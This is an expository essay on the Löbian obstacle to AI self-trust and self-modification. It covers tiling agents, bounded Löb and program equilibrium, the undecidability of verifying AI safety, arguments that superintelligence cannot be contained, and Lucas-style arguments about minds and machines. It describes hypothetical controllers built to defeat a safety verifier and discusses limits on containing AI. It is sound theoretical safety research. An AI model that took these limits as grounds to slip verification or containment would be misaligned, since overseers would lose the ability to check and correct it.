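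Letting the controller simply believe its own notes is risky, as a parable from the time of MIRI's December 2013 workshop explains. A young mathematician tells you a surprising theorem. When you ask for the proof, she says that she heard the theorem from her thesis advisor, who accepts exactly the same kinds of proof as she does and never states a theorem without having proved it. The advisor's proof is that she heard it from her own advisor, and so on. In the parable, history has no beginning, so neither does the line of advisors. Each advisor has a slightly different proof, since each refers to a different advisor, but nobody has ever proved the theorem in any other way, so it could be any statement, even a false one such as 0 = 1.

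The advisors could also be one machine on successive days, with each day's note relying on the note from the day before. This machine accepts its theorem from an endless chain of earlier notes, much as the agent with the button puts off its task forever. Sound theories in a stack such as T+n do not allow this, because each mathematician can trust only an advisor with a weaker theory. The level drops with each step back, so after finitely many advisors there is one who proved the theorem.

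Something has to decrease along the line, but it need not be mathematical strength. The machine could use PA every day and label each theorem with the number of times "it is provable that" stands in front of it. A theorem with a full proof gets 0. If Friday's note has the number 1,584 and Saturday's note relies on it, Saturday's number must be at least 1,585. If it is 1,585, anyone who follows the notes back from Saturday will find the original proof after at most 1,585 days. An agent that may act on a proof of φ, □φ, □□φ and so on can use any of these notes, as long as the note is numbered.

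## Which assumptions produce the obstacle

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff claim that three principles together generate the obstacle. Under the Vingean principle, an agent must approve its successor without knowing the successor's specific thoughts and actions. Under the tiling principle, it must be able to approve successors that are built and justified the same way it is. Under the naturalistic principle, it must judge building or changing an agent by the same criterion as any other action. An agent that drops one of the three can approve a successor, but doing so has drawbacks. The argument also depends on some facts about logic and on requiring that trust take the form of a theorem and that the agent act only on proofs.

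### Predicting the successor

The Vingean principle is named after the science fiction writer Vernor Vinge, who argued that nobody can foresee in detail what a mind smarter than their own will do. The chess computer Deep Blue shows why the principle is reasonable. Its engineers could not predict which move it would make in a given position. If they could, they could have beaten the world champion themselves by playing those moves. They still had good reason to expect it to play well, because they knew that it searched about 200 million positions a second for moves that led to a strong position.

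Without the principle, A1 could demand to see each of A0's proofs before A0 acts. For example, the first tank controller could keep control of the valve while the second only sends it proposals with proofs attached. Löb's theorem does not interfere, because the first controller can check every proof itself. This arrangement is sensible for many purposes, but the first controller has to stay switched on and keep up with every action, so the second does not replace it. A machine that rewrites its own software has no earlier version left to do the checking, unless the designer keeps the old checker as a part of the machine that never improves.

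### Building something weaker

Without the tiling principle, A1 can give A0 a weaker theory, as a parent in ZF does when it builds a successor in PA. It can also build a device with no theorem prover, such as a float that shuts the valve when the water rises. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff wanted the tiling principle because an AI that improves itself many times should not lose some of its reasoning with each improvement.

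Demski and colleagues define tiling more broadly, saying that a set of properties tiles if an agent that has them is not motivated to change them. They doubt that a desirable property can usually tile alone. For example, if a controller stays careful only because it checks proofs, each rewrite must also preserve the checking and whatever maintains it.

### One rule for the valve and another for the software

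The naturalistic principle treats the agent as part of the world. Its memory consists of the same kind of matter as the valve, and a change to its code is an event with consequences, like any other. A designer who gives up the principle can split the criterion of action in two:

- The agent takes an outward action b only if T ⊢ b → (∅ ∨ G).
- The agent makes a change m to itself only if T ⊢ m → (after m, the agent follows both of these rules).

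If the tank controller wants to install a faster proof checker, the rule for self-changes requires it to prove that the new program allows an outward action only with a valid proof in T, and makes further self-changes only with a proof of the required kind. It can prove both by reading the new program. It does not have to prove that T's theorems are true, so the obstacle does not arise and the new program can also use T.

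Even so, the controller cannot prove that every later version will follow both rules. It can prove this for the new program, but for the version after that, it can prove only that T will contain a proof that the version follows them. It would need the soundness schema again to conclude that the version will follow them. An engineer who believes that T is sound can draw this conclusion for every later version.

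Yudkowsky and Herreshoff object that an outside device could get around the boundary between the two rules. The boundary is also hard to draw. If the controller assembles a second controller from spare parts, the assembly is an outward action, and the proof needed to permit it again lacks the line about T's proofs. The designer could count the assembly as a self-change, but would then have to decide whether a repair robot, or a note telling a technician which program to install, counts as one too.

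The rule for self-changes also does not require a change to be useful. A rewrite that makes the controller a thousand times slower satisfies it, because the slow program follows both rules. So does a rewrite that requires a ten-minute restart with the inlet valve open, during which the tank overflows. The designer could add that a self-change must provably lead to ∅ or G. The controller would then have to show that its later actions turn out well, which requires the premise that T's theorems are true.

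### Theories with less arithmetic

Löb's theorem applies only to theories with enough arithmetic to calculate codes and reason about proofs. It is natural to assume that an agent that designs software uses such a theory, because reasoning about arbitrary programs takes about as much arithmetic. But some weaker theories prove their own consistency. Dan Willard, a computer scientist at the University at Albany, began publishing examples in the 1990s.

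Willard's theories replace addition and multiplication as basic operations with subtraction and division, which never produce larger numbers. The theories can still express that 12 is the product of 2 and 6, since 12 divided by 6 is 2, but they cannot prove that every two numbers have a product. The proof of Gödel's second theorem needs ever larger codes, so it fails without a guarantee that these exist. One can then add an axiom that asserts the consistency of the whole theory, including this axiom, without creating a contradiction. One can also add true Π1 statements as axioms.

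Willard's theories show that the assumption about arithmetic matters, but they would be a poor choice for an agent that has to reason about computers. Even with a Π1 goal, where A1 only has to know that A0's theory is consistent, there are two difficulties. First, A1 gets from "consistent" to "right about the tank" by arguing that the theory can reproduce any finite calculation. A theory that cannot prove that products exist cannot prove this about itself in general, because the record of a long calculation has an enormous code. Second, in the versions with more arithmetic, the consistency axiom covers only proofs without lemmas, and an agent that reuses its results relies on lemmas all the time.

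### The rules for provability

The three derivability conditions hold for ordinary proofs in PA or ZFC, so a designer cannot drop them. But a designer can interpret □ as something other than provability. Ahrenbach found that the standard logics of knowledge and belief fail for agents that understand self-referential sentences, and looked for logics in which Löb's theorem does not follow.

He allowed self-reference because people understand self-referential sentences, and game theorists use one whenever they speak of common knowledge, which amounts to "φ, and everybody knows this sentence". He also wanted to keep the principles that knowledge is true and that the agent does not believe a contradiction, so he gave up positive introspection, the principle that an agent that believes something believes that it believes it (rule 3 with "believes" in place of "proves"). He also omitted negative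 introspection, the principle that an agent that does not believe something believes that it does not, because it would imply positive introspection.

Something still has to connect belief with knowledge. Writing B for "the agent believes" and K for "the agent knows", Ahrenbach proposes

Bφ → ¬B¬Kφ.

In the first logic, a controller that believes the tank is half full may be unsure whether it knows this, but it must not believe that it doesn't know it. The second, weaker logic requires only that the controller does not *know* that it doesn't know it. Neither logic includes the stronger principle that the agent believes it knows whatever it believes, because that would make the agent overconfident and bring back positive introspection.

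An agent that considers only one situation possible can be a counterexample to Löb's theorem for belief. In that situation p is false, and the agent there also considers only that situation possible, so it doesn't believe p there. "If I believe p, then p" is therefore true in that situation, because its first half is false. The original agent believes this conditional without believing p, which Löb's theorem would rule out.

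The repair works for belief. It does not work for knowledge if the language really contains the self-referential sentences that Ahrenbach insists on. Let L be equivalent to "if the agent knows L, then φ":

1. If the agent knows L, then L is true. (Knowledge is true.)
2. So if the agent knows L, then φ. (Combine line 1 with what L means.)
3. This is L itself, so L is a theorem.
4. The agent knows every theorem, so it knows L.
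5. Therefore φ.

The argument works for any φ and does not use positive introspection. Richard Montague published a theorem of this kind in 1963. Ahrenbach's consistency proof for his axioms applies to a language in which no sentence refers to itself, so it does not reveal the problem.

The five lines also apply to proof-based agents. With "T proves" in place of "the agent knows", they show that a theory with its complete soundness schema is inconsistent if it obeys rule 1. Only Löb's more precise result about a single sentence φ needs rules 2 and 3, so a notion of proof without rule 3 doesn't help a designer who wants the schema for every sentence.

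Changing the notion of proof helps with only a limited set of sentences. In 1936 J. Barkley Rosser proposed counting a proof of φ only if no shorter proof of ¬φ exists. T can prove that no proof of 0 = 1 counts, because 0 ≠ 1 has a short proof and T can check that none of the finitely many shorter candidates proves 0 = 1. A successor whose checker uses Rosser's test will therefore provably never accept 0 = 1. But A1 needs to know that the checker never accepts a false claim about the tank, and the refutation of such a claim may be far longer than the faulty proof, in which case the test would not reject that proof.

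### Limits on the length of proofs

□φ means that φ has a proof of some length, possibly one too long for any computer to check. Suppose A0's checker rejects every proof with more than n symbols, and let □ₙφ mean that φ has a proof of at most n symbols.

For a fixed n, an agent that reasons in PA can trust PA proofs of at most n symbols. Only finitely many axioms of PA are that short, so these proofs together use only a finite part of PA. By a classical result, PA proves that each finite part of itself is sound. It therefore proves □ₙφ → φ for every φ, where □ₙφ means that φ has a PA proof of at most n symbols. A1 can then approve an A0 that works in PA with this limit on proof length.

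But A1's argument gets longer as n grows, and A1 has its own limit. If the argument takes more symbols than A0 may use, A0 cannot repeat it for a successor with the same limit, and the limits fall from one generation to the next much as the levels fall in the stack T+n. PA also has no single proof that covers all n, because that would prove □φ → φ.

Andrew Critch, a mathematician who worked at MIRI, proved a bounded version of Löb's theorem. His result largely rules out avoiding the theorem with a limit on proof length that grows with the problem. Suppose T proves, for all large k, that if φ(k) has a proof of at most f(k) symbols, then φ(k) is true. If f(k) grows fast enough compared with the logarithm of k, which is roughly the number of symbols needed to write k, then T proves φ(k) for all large k.

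Critch wanted to use Löb's theorem rather than escape it. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) describes one of the programs he studied, DupocBot. It plays the Prisoner's Dilemma, a two-player game in which each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. DupocBot(k) reads its opponent's code and searches for a proof of at most k symbols that the opponent will cooperate with it. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise.

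When DupocBot meets its own copy, each seems to wait for a proof about the other, and one would expect both to defect. Critch and colleagues showed in 2022 that they cooperate if k is large enough. Let φ(k) be "DupocBot(k) cooperates with its copy":

1. If φ(k) has a proof of at most k symbols, the program finds it and cooperates, so φ(k) is true. (T proves this by reading the program.)
2. By the bounded version of Löb's theorem, T proves φ(k) for all large k.
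3. For large k, this proof fits within k symbols, so both programs find it and cooperate.

Here the step from "provable" to "true" is harmless because a proof that DupocBot cooperates causes it to cooperate. A1 cannot justify its missing line in a similar way, because a proof that the tank is safe does not make the tank safe.

Duclaux and colleagues checked their theory of such programs in Lean 4, a proof checker. As far as they know, nobody had done this before for programs with limited resources. Where an outcome depends on an open question about the length of proofs, their theorem takes the answer as an assumption. They also assume that the programs' proof system is sound, so that DupocBot never cooperates with a program that defects. They can assume this because they reason about the programs from outside.

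### Trust that is not a theorem

One can accept all of this logic and still deny that A1 has a problem. A chess program follows the rules in its code without proving that they are the rules of chess. If its programmer forgot castling, the program would reason validly from the remaining rules but sometimes reach wrong conclusions, and no proof inside the program could reveal this. Any agent that acts on proofs similarly relies on its symbols matching the world. On this view, A1 already relies on T whenever it acts, so it should also rely on T when A0 acts, and a definition of trust is faulty if it implies that an agent cannot trust its exact copy.

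The difficulty is to say what A1 should do differently. Suppose it has a Π1 goal and takes the consistency of T for granted when it makes decisions, without adding an axiom to T. Its criterion for an action a becomes:

T ⊢ Con(T) → (a → (∅ ∨ G)).

A1 can now approve an A0 that uses the old criterion, because Con(T) is all it needs to trust proofs in T about such a goal. But A1 wants to build an agent like itself, with the new criterion:

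1. A0 takes an action b only if T proves Con(T) → (b → (∅ ∨ G)).
2. This amounts to a proof of b → (∅ ∨ G) in the theory T plus Con(T). Call this theory T′.
3. To trust A0's proofs, A1 needs Con(T′), and it may assume only Con(T). It therefore needs a proof of Con(T′) in T′.
4. By Gödel's second theorem, T′ contains no such proof if it is consistent.

A belief that A1 keeps outside its axioms works like an axiom if it affects A1's decisions. If it doesn't affect them, A1 will still refuse to build A0.

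A1 does not need to consider A0's other beliefs as long as it accepts only valid proofs in T from A0. This lets A1 delegate the search for proofs to A0, but not control of the valve before those proofs exist.

The designer could also give A1 standing permission to build any machine with the same checker and the same permission. If T is sound, no successor will do harm by acting on its proofs. This seems to me the best version of the proposal, but it is a special rule for building agents, so it gives up the naturalistic principle, as the split criterion does. The objection is right that Löb's theorem gives A1 no reason to doubt its own proofs, but an agent with a single criterion still cannot license a successor that uses the same theory.

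### Agents that weigh probabilities

The last assumption is that the agent acts only on proofs. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff made it to get a simple model that shows the difficulty clearly. Demski and colleagues credit Stuart Armstrong with observing in 2013 that Löb's theorem does not hold for probabilistic reasoning. An agent that gives probability 1 to every theorem of PA can also give probability 0.99 to Con(PA), which PA cannot prove.

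For the two registers, suppose A1 expects A0 to act and is 99.5 percent sure that T's theorems about the registers are true. If a false theorem costs $1000, building A0 is worth

0.995 × $20 − 0.005 × $1000 = $14.90,

so A1 builds it. At 97 percent, the result would be −$10.60 and A1 would leave the registers alone. A1 no longer needs the missing line as a theorem, only a high enough probability for it.

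This calculation settles one decision, but it does not show that an agent will be content with how its later self decides. Armstrong did not prove this either, but Demski and colleagues set out to. They say that one agent trusts another if, given the chance, it would not prefer to modify the other. Trust in this sense is always relative to a particular set of possible modifications, and it does not require a proof that the other agent's conclusions are true.

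They study agents that follow updateless decision theory, which Wei Dai proposed in 2009. Such an agent takes the action it would have wanted to commit to before it saw its present evidence. The standard example is a game with a fair coin and a perfect predictor. On heads, the predictor asks the agent for $10. On tails, it pays the agent $100 if the agent would have paid on heads. Before the toss, a policy of paying is worth

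0.5 × (−$10) + 0.5 × $100 = $45.

An agent that decides only after seeing heads keeps its $10, so before the toss it would want to rewrite itself into an agent that pays. An updateless agent already pays and has no reason to rewrite itself.

In one version of the theory, the agent chooses a complete policy at the start, with a response to every possible observation. Tiling then takes a few lines to prove. Demski and colleagues assume that the world is fair, meaning that results depend on what the agent does and not on how its program arrives at it. For every policy that includes a self-change, another policy behaves the same way without the change and is worth just as much, so the agent never strictly prefers the self-change. They find this unsatisfying because one calculation settles everything and leaves the agent no later decisions to trust, and the Vingean principle rules out settling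 everything in advance.

The other version chooses each action when the occasion arises, and can fail to coordinate with itself. Suppose an agent chooses between a green and a red button twice, and doesn't remember the first choice when it makes the second. It gets $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for pressing red both times, and nothing otherwise. If it expects its other choice to be red, it presses red, so it would do better to rewrite itself into the version that chooses a whole policy. Such cases can be ruled out by assuming that each part of a better policy, judged separately, always looks at least as good. Demski and colleagues prove a tiling theorem on this basis, but call the requirement "a bold and unjustifiable assumption" because the agent then trusts itself without reasoning about how it decides.

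Their main theorem does include such reasoning. Each self-change may fix only one response to one other observation, and may not force a further self-change. Take a controller that could rewire itself now so that it will shut the valve if it later sees high water:

1. Rewiring is worth the same as going through the motions of rewiring and then shutting the valve at high water anyway. (This is a finer version of the fairness assumption.)
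2. That is worth no more than the best pair of an ordinary action now and a response at high water.
3. The best pair is worth no more than the best ordinary action now, given that the later response will be whichever one belongs to the best pair. (They call this assumption Faith in Joint Argmax.)
4. The controller is certain that the response from the best pair is also the one that looks best at high water by itself. (This assumes that its choices are coordinated.)
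5. It is certain that it will choose the response that looks best. (It knows its own decision procedure.)
6. So the condition in line 3 tells it nothing new, and rewiring is worth no more than the best ordinary action.

The controller satisfies the Vingean principle because it needs to know only how it will decide, not whether it will shut the valve at high water.

The result depends heavily on line 3, which requires the controller to value "whatever I will choose" at least as highly as it would if it knew the choice. Demski and colleagues compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know the move, and consider it almost a violation of the Vingean principle. The assumption also plays much the same role as the soundness schema in A1's argument, since it lets the agent infer how good its later self's decisions are from how that self makes them. No counterpart of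 Löb's theorem is known to forbid the assumption here, but the result does not explain how an agent could come to believe it.

The restriction to one response at a time is also severe. Demski and colleagues think it can be relaxed, though perhaps not completely for agents that learn, because no finite amount of experience shows all the consequences of a permanent change. The agent must also assign probabilities to statements about its own probabilities. Christiano's probabilistic logic allows this, but it requires calculations that no computer can carry out.

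A more realistic agent would be uncertain about mathematics as well, because it has not had time to work everything out. *Logical Induction*, a 2016 paper by Scott Garrabrant and colleagues, describes how to assign probabilities to mathematical sentences and improve them with further thought. But the early probabilities can be almost anything, so an updateless agent that asks what it would have committed to at the start may get a nearly arbitrary answer. Demski and colleagues conjecture some conditions that would help, but do not yet have a tiling theorem for such agents.

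Engineers who build self-modifying software have replaced proofs with tests. The Darwin Gödel Machine, a 2025 program that rewrites its own code, tests each new version on programming problems and keeps an archive of working versions to build on. Other designs accept a change only with a certificate, such as a statistical bound on the chance that the change makes the system worse, but these chances add up over many changes.

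## How this differs from the undecidability of checking arbitrary programs

The Löbian obstacle differs from the better-known result that no method can decide, for every program, whether the program is safe. That result need not stop a parent, which has to approve only one successor and may choose a design that it fully understands.

### The halting problem and Rice's theorem

A yes-or-no question about programs is decidable if a single program can answer it correctly, in finite time, for every program it receives. The halting problem, which asks whether a given program will ever stop, is undecidable. Alan Turing showed this in 1936 in a slightly different form.

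Safety is undecidable for a similar reason. Suppose an engineer claims that her verifier V can read any tank controller's program and correctly answer "safe" or "unsafe". Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024), in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, describe a program that defeats any such verifier. For the tank, it works like this:

1. The controller contains a copy of V and can print its own code.
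2. It runs V on that code.
3. If V answers "safe", the controller opens the inlet valve until the tank overflows. If V answers "unsafe", it keeps the valve shut forever.

V is wrong about this controller either way.

In the early 1950s Henry Gordon Rice proved a much more general result about the function a program computes, meaning which outputs it gives for which inputs. If some programs compute functions with a given property and others don't, no method can decide for every program whether its function has that property. The theorem does not cover properties of the program's text, such as having fewer than 100 lines. It also does not directly cover what a program does while it runs, so *Safety Is Π1, Provability Is Σ1* (Kang and Kim, 2026) derives the undecidability of safety from the halting problem instead.

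A long enough simulation will show that a controller eventually lets the tank overflow, but no finite simulation can show that a controller never will. Kang and Kim prove that cleverer testing doesn't remove this difficulty. Any program that proposes test inputs, however well trained, combined with any computable rule for when to stop testing, will report no fault for infinitely many unsafe programs.

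Strictly speaking, these results don't apply to real computers. A computer with n bits of memory has at most 2ⁿ states, so in principle one could check them all. But even 1,000 bits give more than 10³⁰⁰ states, which is too many to check in practice.

### Undecidability arguments about AI

In *Superintelligence cannot be contained*, Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2016) apply the halting problem to machines far more intelligent than any human. They take an arbitrary program and write a second one that runs the first and then harms people. The second program does harm if and only if the first one halts, so a general test for harm would solve the halting problem. They conclude that containment is impossible by also assuming that a superintelligent machine can run any program on any input.

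CSER's *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from a Cambridge centre that studies existential risk, objects to that paper's added assumption. A person with pencil and paper can also carry out any program, but people have reasons for what they choose to calculate, and engineers could design an AI not to run arbitrary programs.

Brcic and Yampolskiy (2021), in *Impossibility Results in AI*, collect dozens of limits and conclude that the deductive ones rule out complete guarantees of security. Their survey lists Rice's theorem, the undecidability results and Löb's theorem as separate entries. Their own new results concern other subjects, such as explanations and cloned agents.

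*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) comes closer to the Löbian obstacle because it considers systems that modify themselves. In its model, a fixed rule turns each program into its next version. Gumbau Mezquita proves that for certain rules, no algorithm can decide for every program whether the old and new versions are either both safe or both unsafe. He concludes that no algorithm can tell whether a system already known to be safe will remain safe after its next change.

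This conclusion does not follow, and his own example shows why. In the example, a program counts as safe if it gives an output for every input, and the change removes its output for every input except 0. The new version is never safe, so an algorithm that always answers "no" is right about every system known to be safe. The undecidable question is whether the old version was safe.

The conclusion is correct for some other definitions of safety. Suppose a program counts as safe if it gives the right output for input 0, and the new version gives this output only if the old one halts on input 1. Knowing that the old version is safe then doesn't help determine whether the new one is. But even this result only rules out a method that works for all programs, and an agent that chooses its own modifications can reject any it cannot verify.

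### Verifying one program

Melo and colleagues answer the undecidability argument by restricting the class of programs. They propose starting from parts with a proven property and combining them only in ways that preserve it. In one such design, a judge function checks each output of an AI model and replaces any it rejects with a harmless one. The model must always halt, since otherwise there may be no output to check, so they also limit how long the whole system can run. Halting makes it possible to check whether a system is aligned with its designers' goals, though the check may take enormous resources. They stress that halting does not make the system aligned.

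Gumbau Mezquita replies that checking one finite system does not provide a guarantee for all of them, and that a self-modifying AI could become any of them. This is a fair objection to certifying an AI only once, but a parent agent can demand a new proof for each successor it builds.

As CSER points out, Pythagoras' theorem has a proof even though no procedure settles every mathematical statement. Similarly, no method can determine whether Turing machines of every size halt, but in 2024 an online collaboration called the Busy Beaver Challenge settled the question for all five-state machines with a computer-checked proof. These included about 40 machines that, according to Alfonseca and colleagues, experts had believed but not proved would run forever.

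A finite proof can cover an endless run by using an invariant, a property that holds at the start and that no step of the program destroys. Suppose the tank holds 400 litres and starts empty, and the open inlet adds at most 5 litres a minute. Each minute, the controller opens the valve only if the tank contains at most 395 litres. The invariant is "the tank contains at most 400 litres":

1. It holds at the start, because the tank is empty.
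2. If the level is at most 395, one more minute of inflow brings it to at most 400.
3. If the level is above 395, the valve stays shut and the level does not rise.

The tank therefore never overflows, however long the controller runs.

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff note in a footnote to their 2013 paper that Rice's theorem concerns arbitrary programs, whereas an agent can choose a successor that it is able to understand. They cite Intel's verified processors as evidence that engineers can prove large systems correct. Testing would be no substitute for proof in such cases, because a circuit that divides one 64-bit number by another has 2¹²⁸ possible pairs of inputs, and trying a billion pairs a second would take about 10²² years. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) proposes using such proofs for AI but acknowledges that they are often hard to produce even for relatively simple programs.

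### A successor of ten lines

The Löbian obstacle remains even if the successor is as simple as possible. Return to the two registers, where the goal is a sum of 8 and a product of 12, and let the parent reason in T. It considers building a machine E that also uses T. Apart from a standard proof checker, E's program fits in ten lines:

E goes through all the proofs in T. If one proves "if E writes 3 and 5, the outcome is ∅ or G", E writes 3 and 5 and stops.

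E is useless, since it considers only one action and that action is wrong. But it follows the same rule as A0, and it does no harm if T is consistent:

1. Suppose E does write 3 and 5. It has then found a proof in T that if it writes them, the outcome is ∅ or G.
2. E's run up to that moment is a finite calculation, so T can reproduce it and prove that E writes 3 and 5.
3. T therefore proves that the outcome is ∅ or G. It also proves that the product is 15, so that the outcome is neither.
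4. So T is inconsistent.

Suppose that T proves "E never writes 3 and 5". Then T also proves "if E writes 3 and 5, the outcome is ∅ or G", because T has ruled out the first half. E will find this proof and write 3 and 5, which again makes T inconsistent. So if T is consistent, E is harmless, but T cannot prove that it is.

The parent can read every line of E's program and knows exactly how it works, but it cannot prove that T is consistent. Making the program simpler would not help with that.

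### Four kinds of successor

To license a successor that acts on proofs, the parent needs to know that the program acts only on valid proofs and that the conclusions of those proofs are true. Undecidability can prevent it from learning the first, and Löb's theorem the second. Suppose the parent reasons in ZF:

| Successor | Does undecidability get in the way? | Does the Löbian obstacle apply? |
|---|---|---|
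| A short, verified proof checker that uses PA | No, the parent can read the program | No, ZF proves that PA is sound |
| The same checker, using ZF | No, the parent can read the program | Yes, ZF cannot prove its own soundness |
| An arbitrary program that uses no proofs | Yes, no method works for all such programs | No, there is no theory to trust |
| An arbitrary program that acts on proofs in ZF | Yes, no general method shows that it accepts only valid proofs | Yes, even if it does accept only valid proofs |

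Even a program of a few lines can be hard to check. For instance, a controller could keep the inlet valve shut while it searches for an even number above 2 that is not the sum of two primes, and open the valve for good if it finds one. Whether this controller is safe depends on Goldbach's conjecture, which nobody has proved or refuted. The controller uses no proofs, so the parent's difficulty in checking it has nothing to do with trusting a theory.

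The parent can reject this controller. Turing's result rules out a verifier that is always right and always answers yes or no, but not one that sometimes answers "don't know". By rejecting a program it can't verify, the parent may lose a good successor, but it can design another that is easier to verify. The Löbian obstacle is harder to avoid this way, because it affects every successor that acts on proofs in the parent's own theory, however clearly the program is written.

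### What each remedy leaves unsolved

A parent that reasons in T+1 can license the short checker that uses T, and it can also prove that E is harmless. This removes the obstacle for one step, but a stronger theory does not make safety decidable. Suppose some sound theory proved the safety of every safe controller. One could then simulate any controller until it overflowed while also searching for a proof that it never will. One of the two processes would always end, which would decide safety for every controller, and that is impossible. So every sound theory, T+1,000,000 as well as T, fails to prove some safe controllers safe. *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) uses a measure of complexity to reach a similar conclusion, that no fixed formal system can certify all valid behaviours beyond some threshold of complexity.

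If the parent considers only successors built around a checker it has already verified, it no longer needs a method for arbitrary programs, but it still has to show that what passes the checker is true. The filter that Melo and colleagues propose avoids this as long as a finite calculation can settle whether an output is acceptable. If the output is a new control program and the goal is that the tank never overflows, the filter may need a general proof. The judge function is then a proof checker, and the parent faces the Löbian obstacle again.

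Kang and Kim note that even a proof about one particular program is only as reliable as the theory it uses. An engineer who has checked such a proof can still install the program without first proving that T is consistent. The parent cannot do the same, because it has to approve proofs that its successor has not found yet.

### Self-reference in both results

The two limits have a common source. Brcic and Yampolskiy trace most of the deductive limits in their survey to Lawvere's fixed-point theorem. The same theorem underlies Cantor's diagonal argument, which shows that no list contains all the real numbers, and the liar paradox, in which a speaker claims to be lying.

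The machine E resembles the controller that defeats V, since each looks for approval of its own behaviour and does something harmful if it finds it. But V has to answer for every program, so the controller can always make V wrong, whereas T doesn't have to prove or refute every sentence. If T is consistent, E searches forever and leaves the registers alone, but T never proves that E will do so.

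## Whether people face the same limit

An engineer who goes home on Friday without having decided whether to approve a new plan for the valve expects to decide sensibly on Monday, even though she has no proof that her reasoning will be correct. A tank controller that reasons in a theory T cannot rely on its later decisions in this way, because it cannot prove that its own later proofs will lead to good actions. Either people can do something that no such machine can, or their reasoning does not meet the conditions of Löb's theorem.

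Several authors have defended the first possibility, arguing from Gödel's theorems that human minds are not machines. Their arguments depend on a premise about trusting one's own reasoning.

### Lucas's argument that minds are not machines

The Oxford philosopher John Lucas gave the best-known version in *Minds, Machines and Goedel* (1961):

1. A machine has a definite number of initial assumptions and types of operation. One can write these down as axioms and rules of inference, so whatever the machine produces as true is a theorem of some formal theory F.
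2. If F is consistent and contains simple arithmetic, it does not prove Gödel's sentence for F, which is equivalent to its own unprovability in F.
3. We can see that this sentence is true.
4. So a mind can do something that the machine cannot, and the machine is not an adequate model of the mind.

Lucas compares the dispute to a game in which a mechanist, someone who thinks that the mind is a machine, must name one definite machine. Lucas then points to that machine's Gödel sentence, which it cannot prove. If the mechanist adds this sentence to the axioms, the result is a different machine with a different Gödel sentence. A device that keeps adding such sentences forever doesn't help, because it follows a rule, and the enlarged theory again has a Gödel sentence. These machines form a stack much like T+1, T+2 and so on up to T+ω, and Lucas thinks that a mind can always go one level higher.

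Alan Turing had remarked in 1950 that such a triumph over one machine is petty, since nobody can triumph over all machines at once. Lucas answered that he only needs to beat whichever machine the mechanist names, because the mechanist claims that some single machine can do everything a mind can.

The third premise is the weak point. Gödel's proof shows only that the sentence is true if F is consistent. F can prove this conditional too, as the philosopher Hilary Putnam pointed out in 1960. To do better than F, Lucas has to know that F is consistent. If F is the theory of his own mind, he has to know that he himself is consistent.

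### Whether we know that we are consistent

Lucas discusses at length a suggestion that Putnam made to him in conversation, that people are machines, but inconsistent ones. An inconsistent theory proves every sentence, so there would be no sentence that such a machine could not prove.

Lucas replies that our contradictions are mistakes, like the occasional malfunction of a machine, and that we give up one side when we notice them. A truly inconsistent reasoner would be willing to assert anything. He also considers a machine whose inconsistency is hidden by a rule, such as rejecting the longer proof whenever it has proved both p and not-p. He finds this irrational, because accepting a form of argument only until it leads somewhere unwelcome is "special pleading".

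These replies make it plausible that people try to be consistent and mostly succeed in arithmetic, but the third premise requires more than that. Lucas himself mentions that naive set theory was deeply embedded in common sense and turned out to be inconsistent, and he admits that we can't be completely certain about arithmetic either. He still thinks it reasonable for a mind to assert its own consistency, partly because thought would otherwise be impossible. But to show that minds surpass machines, he needs our consistency to be a truth we can see, not just an assumption we can't avoid making.

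The premise is also demanding when F is not the theory of one's own mind. In *On the Question of Whether the Mind Can Be Mechanized, I* (2018), the logician Peter Koellner takes PA and adds the Riemann hypothesis, a famous unproved conjecture, as an axiom. The hypothesis can be written as a Π1 statement, so if it is false, PA can refute it by a finite calculation. The enlarged theory is therefore consistent exactly if the hypothesis is true. To say whether a machine with these axioms is consistent, Lucas would have to settle the Riemann hypothesis.

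Lucas could reply that an ideal mind could tell whether any given theory is consistent. But such a mind could settle every Π1 statement, which no machine can do, so Lucas would be assuming his conclusion that minds are not machines.

### A machine that does not know which machine it is

In a 1951 lecture, Gödel argued more cautiously that either the human mind surpasses every machine, or there are mathematical problems that no human proof could settle. He believed the first, but did not claim to have proved it. He did think he could prove that nobody can consistently name a theory, claim to see with certainty that its axioms and rules are correct, and also believe that it contains all of mathematics. Anyone who sees that the theory is correct also sees that it is consistent, which the theory itself cannot prove. A machine equivalent to the human mind could still exist, as long as we cannot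 see that it is correct. The philosopher Paul Benacerraf raised the same possibility against Lucas in 1967.

The logician William Reinhardt made this idea exact in the 1980s. In the system that Koellner uses to present it, Kφ means that an ideal human mind can prove φ. Besides arithmetic and a standard theory of truth, the system has these principles:

- K holds of every logical truth.
- If Kφ and K(φ → ψ), then Kψ.
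- If Kφ, then φ.
- If Kφ, then KKφ.

No real person satisfies these assumptions. Koellner grants them to Lucas deliberately, because if a mind that satisfies them cannot be shown to surpass every machine, neither can a weaker one.

Reinhardt distinguished three claims that a mechanist might make:

| Claim | Result |
|---|---|
| The mind proves exactly what some machine proves | Consistent with the principles (Reinhardt) |
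| The mind knows that it proves exactly what some machine proves | Consistent with the principles (Carlson) |
| There is a particular machine of which the mind knows this | Inconsistent with the principles (Reinhardt) |

To see why the last claim fails, suppose the mind knows that it proves exactly what machine number 5,012 proves:

1. The mind knows that whatever it proves is true. So it knows that whatever machine 5,012 proves is true, and that this machine is consistent.
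2. The mind and the machine prove the same things, so machine 5,012 proves its own consistency.
3. By Gödel's second theorem, machine 5,012 is inconsistent, which contradicts line 1.

This argument works only if the mind knows which machine it is. A mind that knows only that it is some machine has no particular machine whose consistency it could assert. Similarly, one can know that some lottery ticket will win without knowing which. Reinhardt conjectured that a mind can know it is some machine without contradicting the principles, and Timothy Carlson proved this in 2000 with a much harder construction. Koellner concludes that Lucas's argument fails and that no other argument from these principles can succeed.

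The ideal mind in this system can know that everything it proves is true, which Löb's theorem seems to forbid, because the system's language is restricted. K applies directly to a sentence, as "not" does, rather than to the sentence's code number, so L cannot be constructed as it was in Löb's proof. Koellner notes that without this restriction the principles lead to a contradiction. Ahrenbach's logics of knowledge depend on the same restriction.

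### Penrose's two arguments

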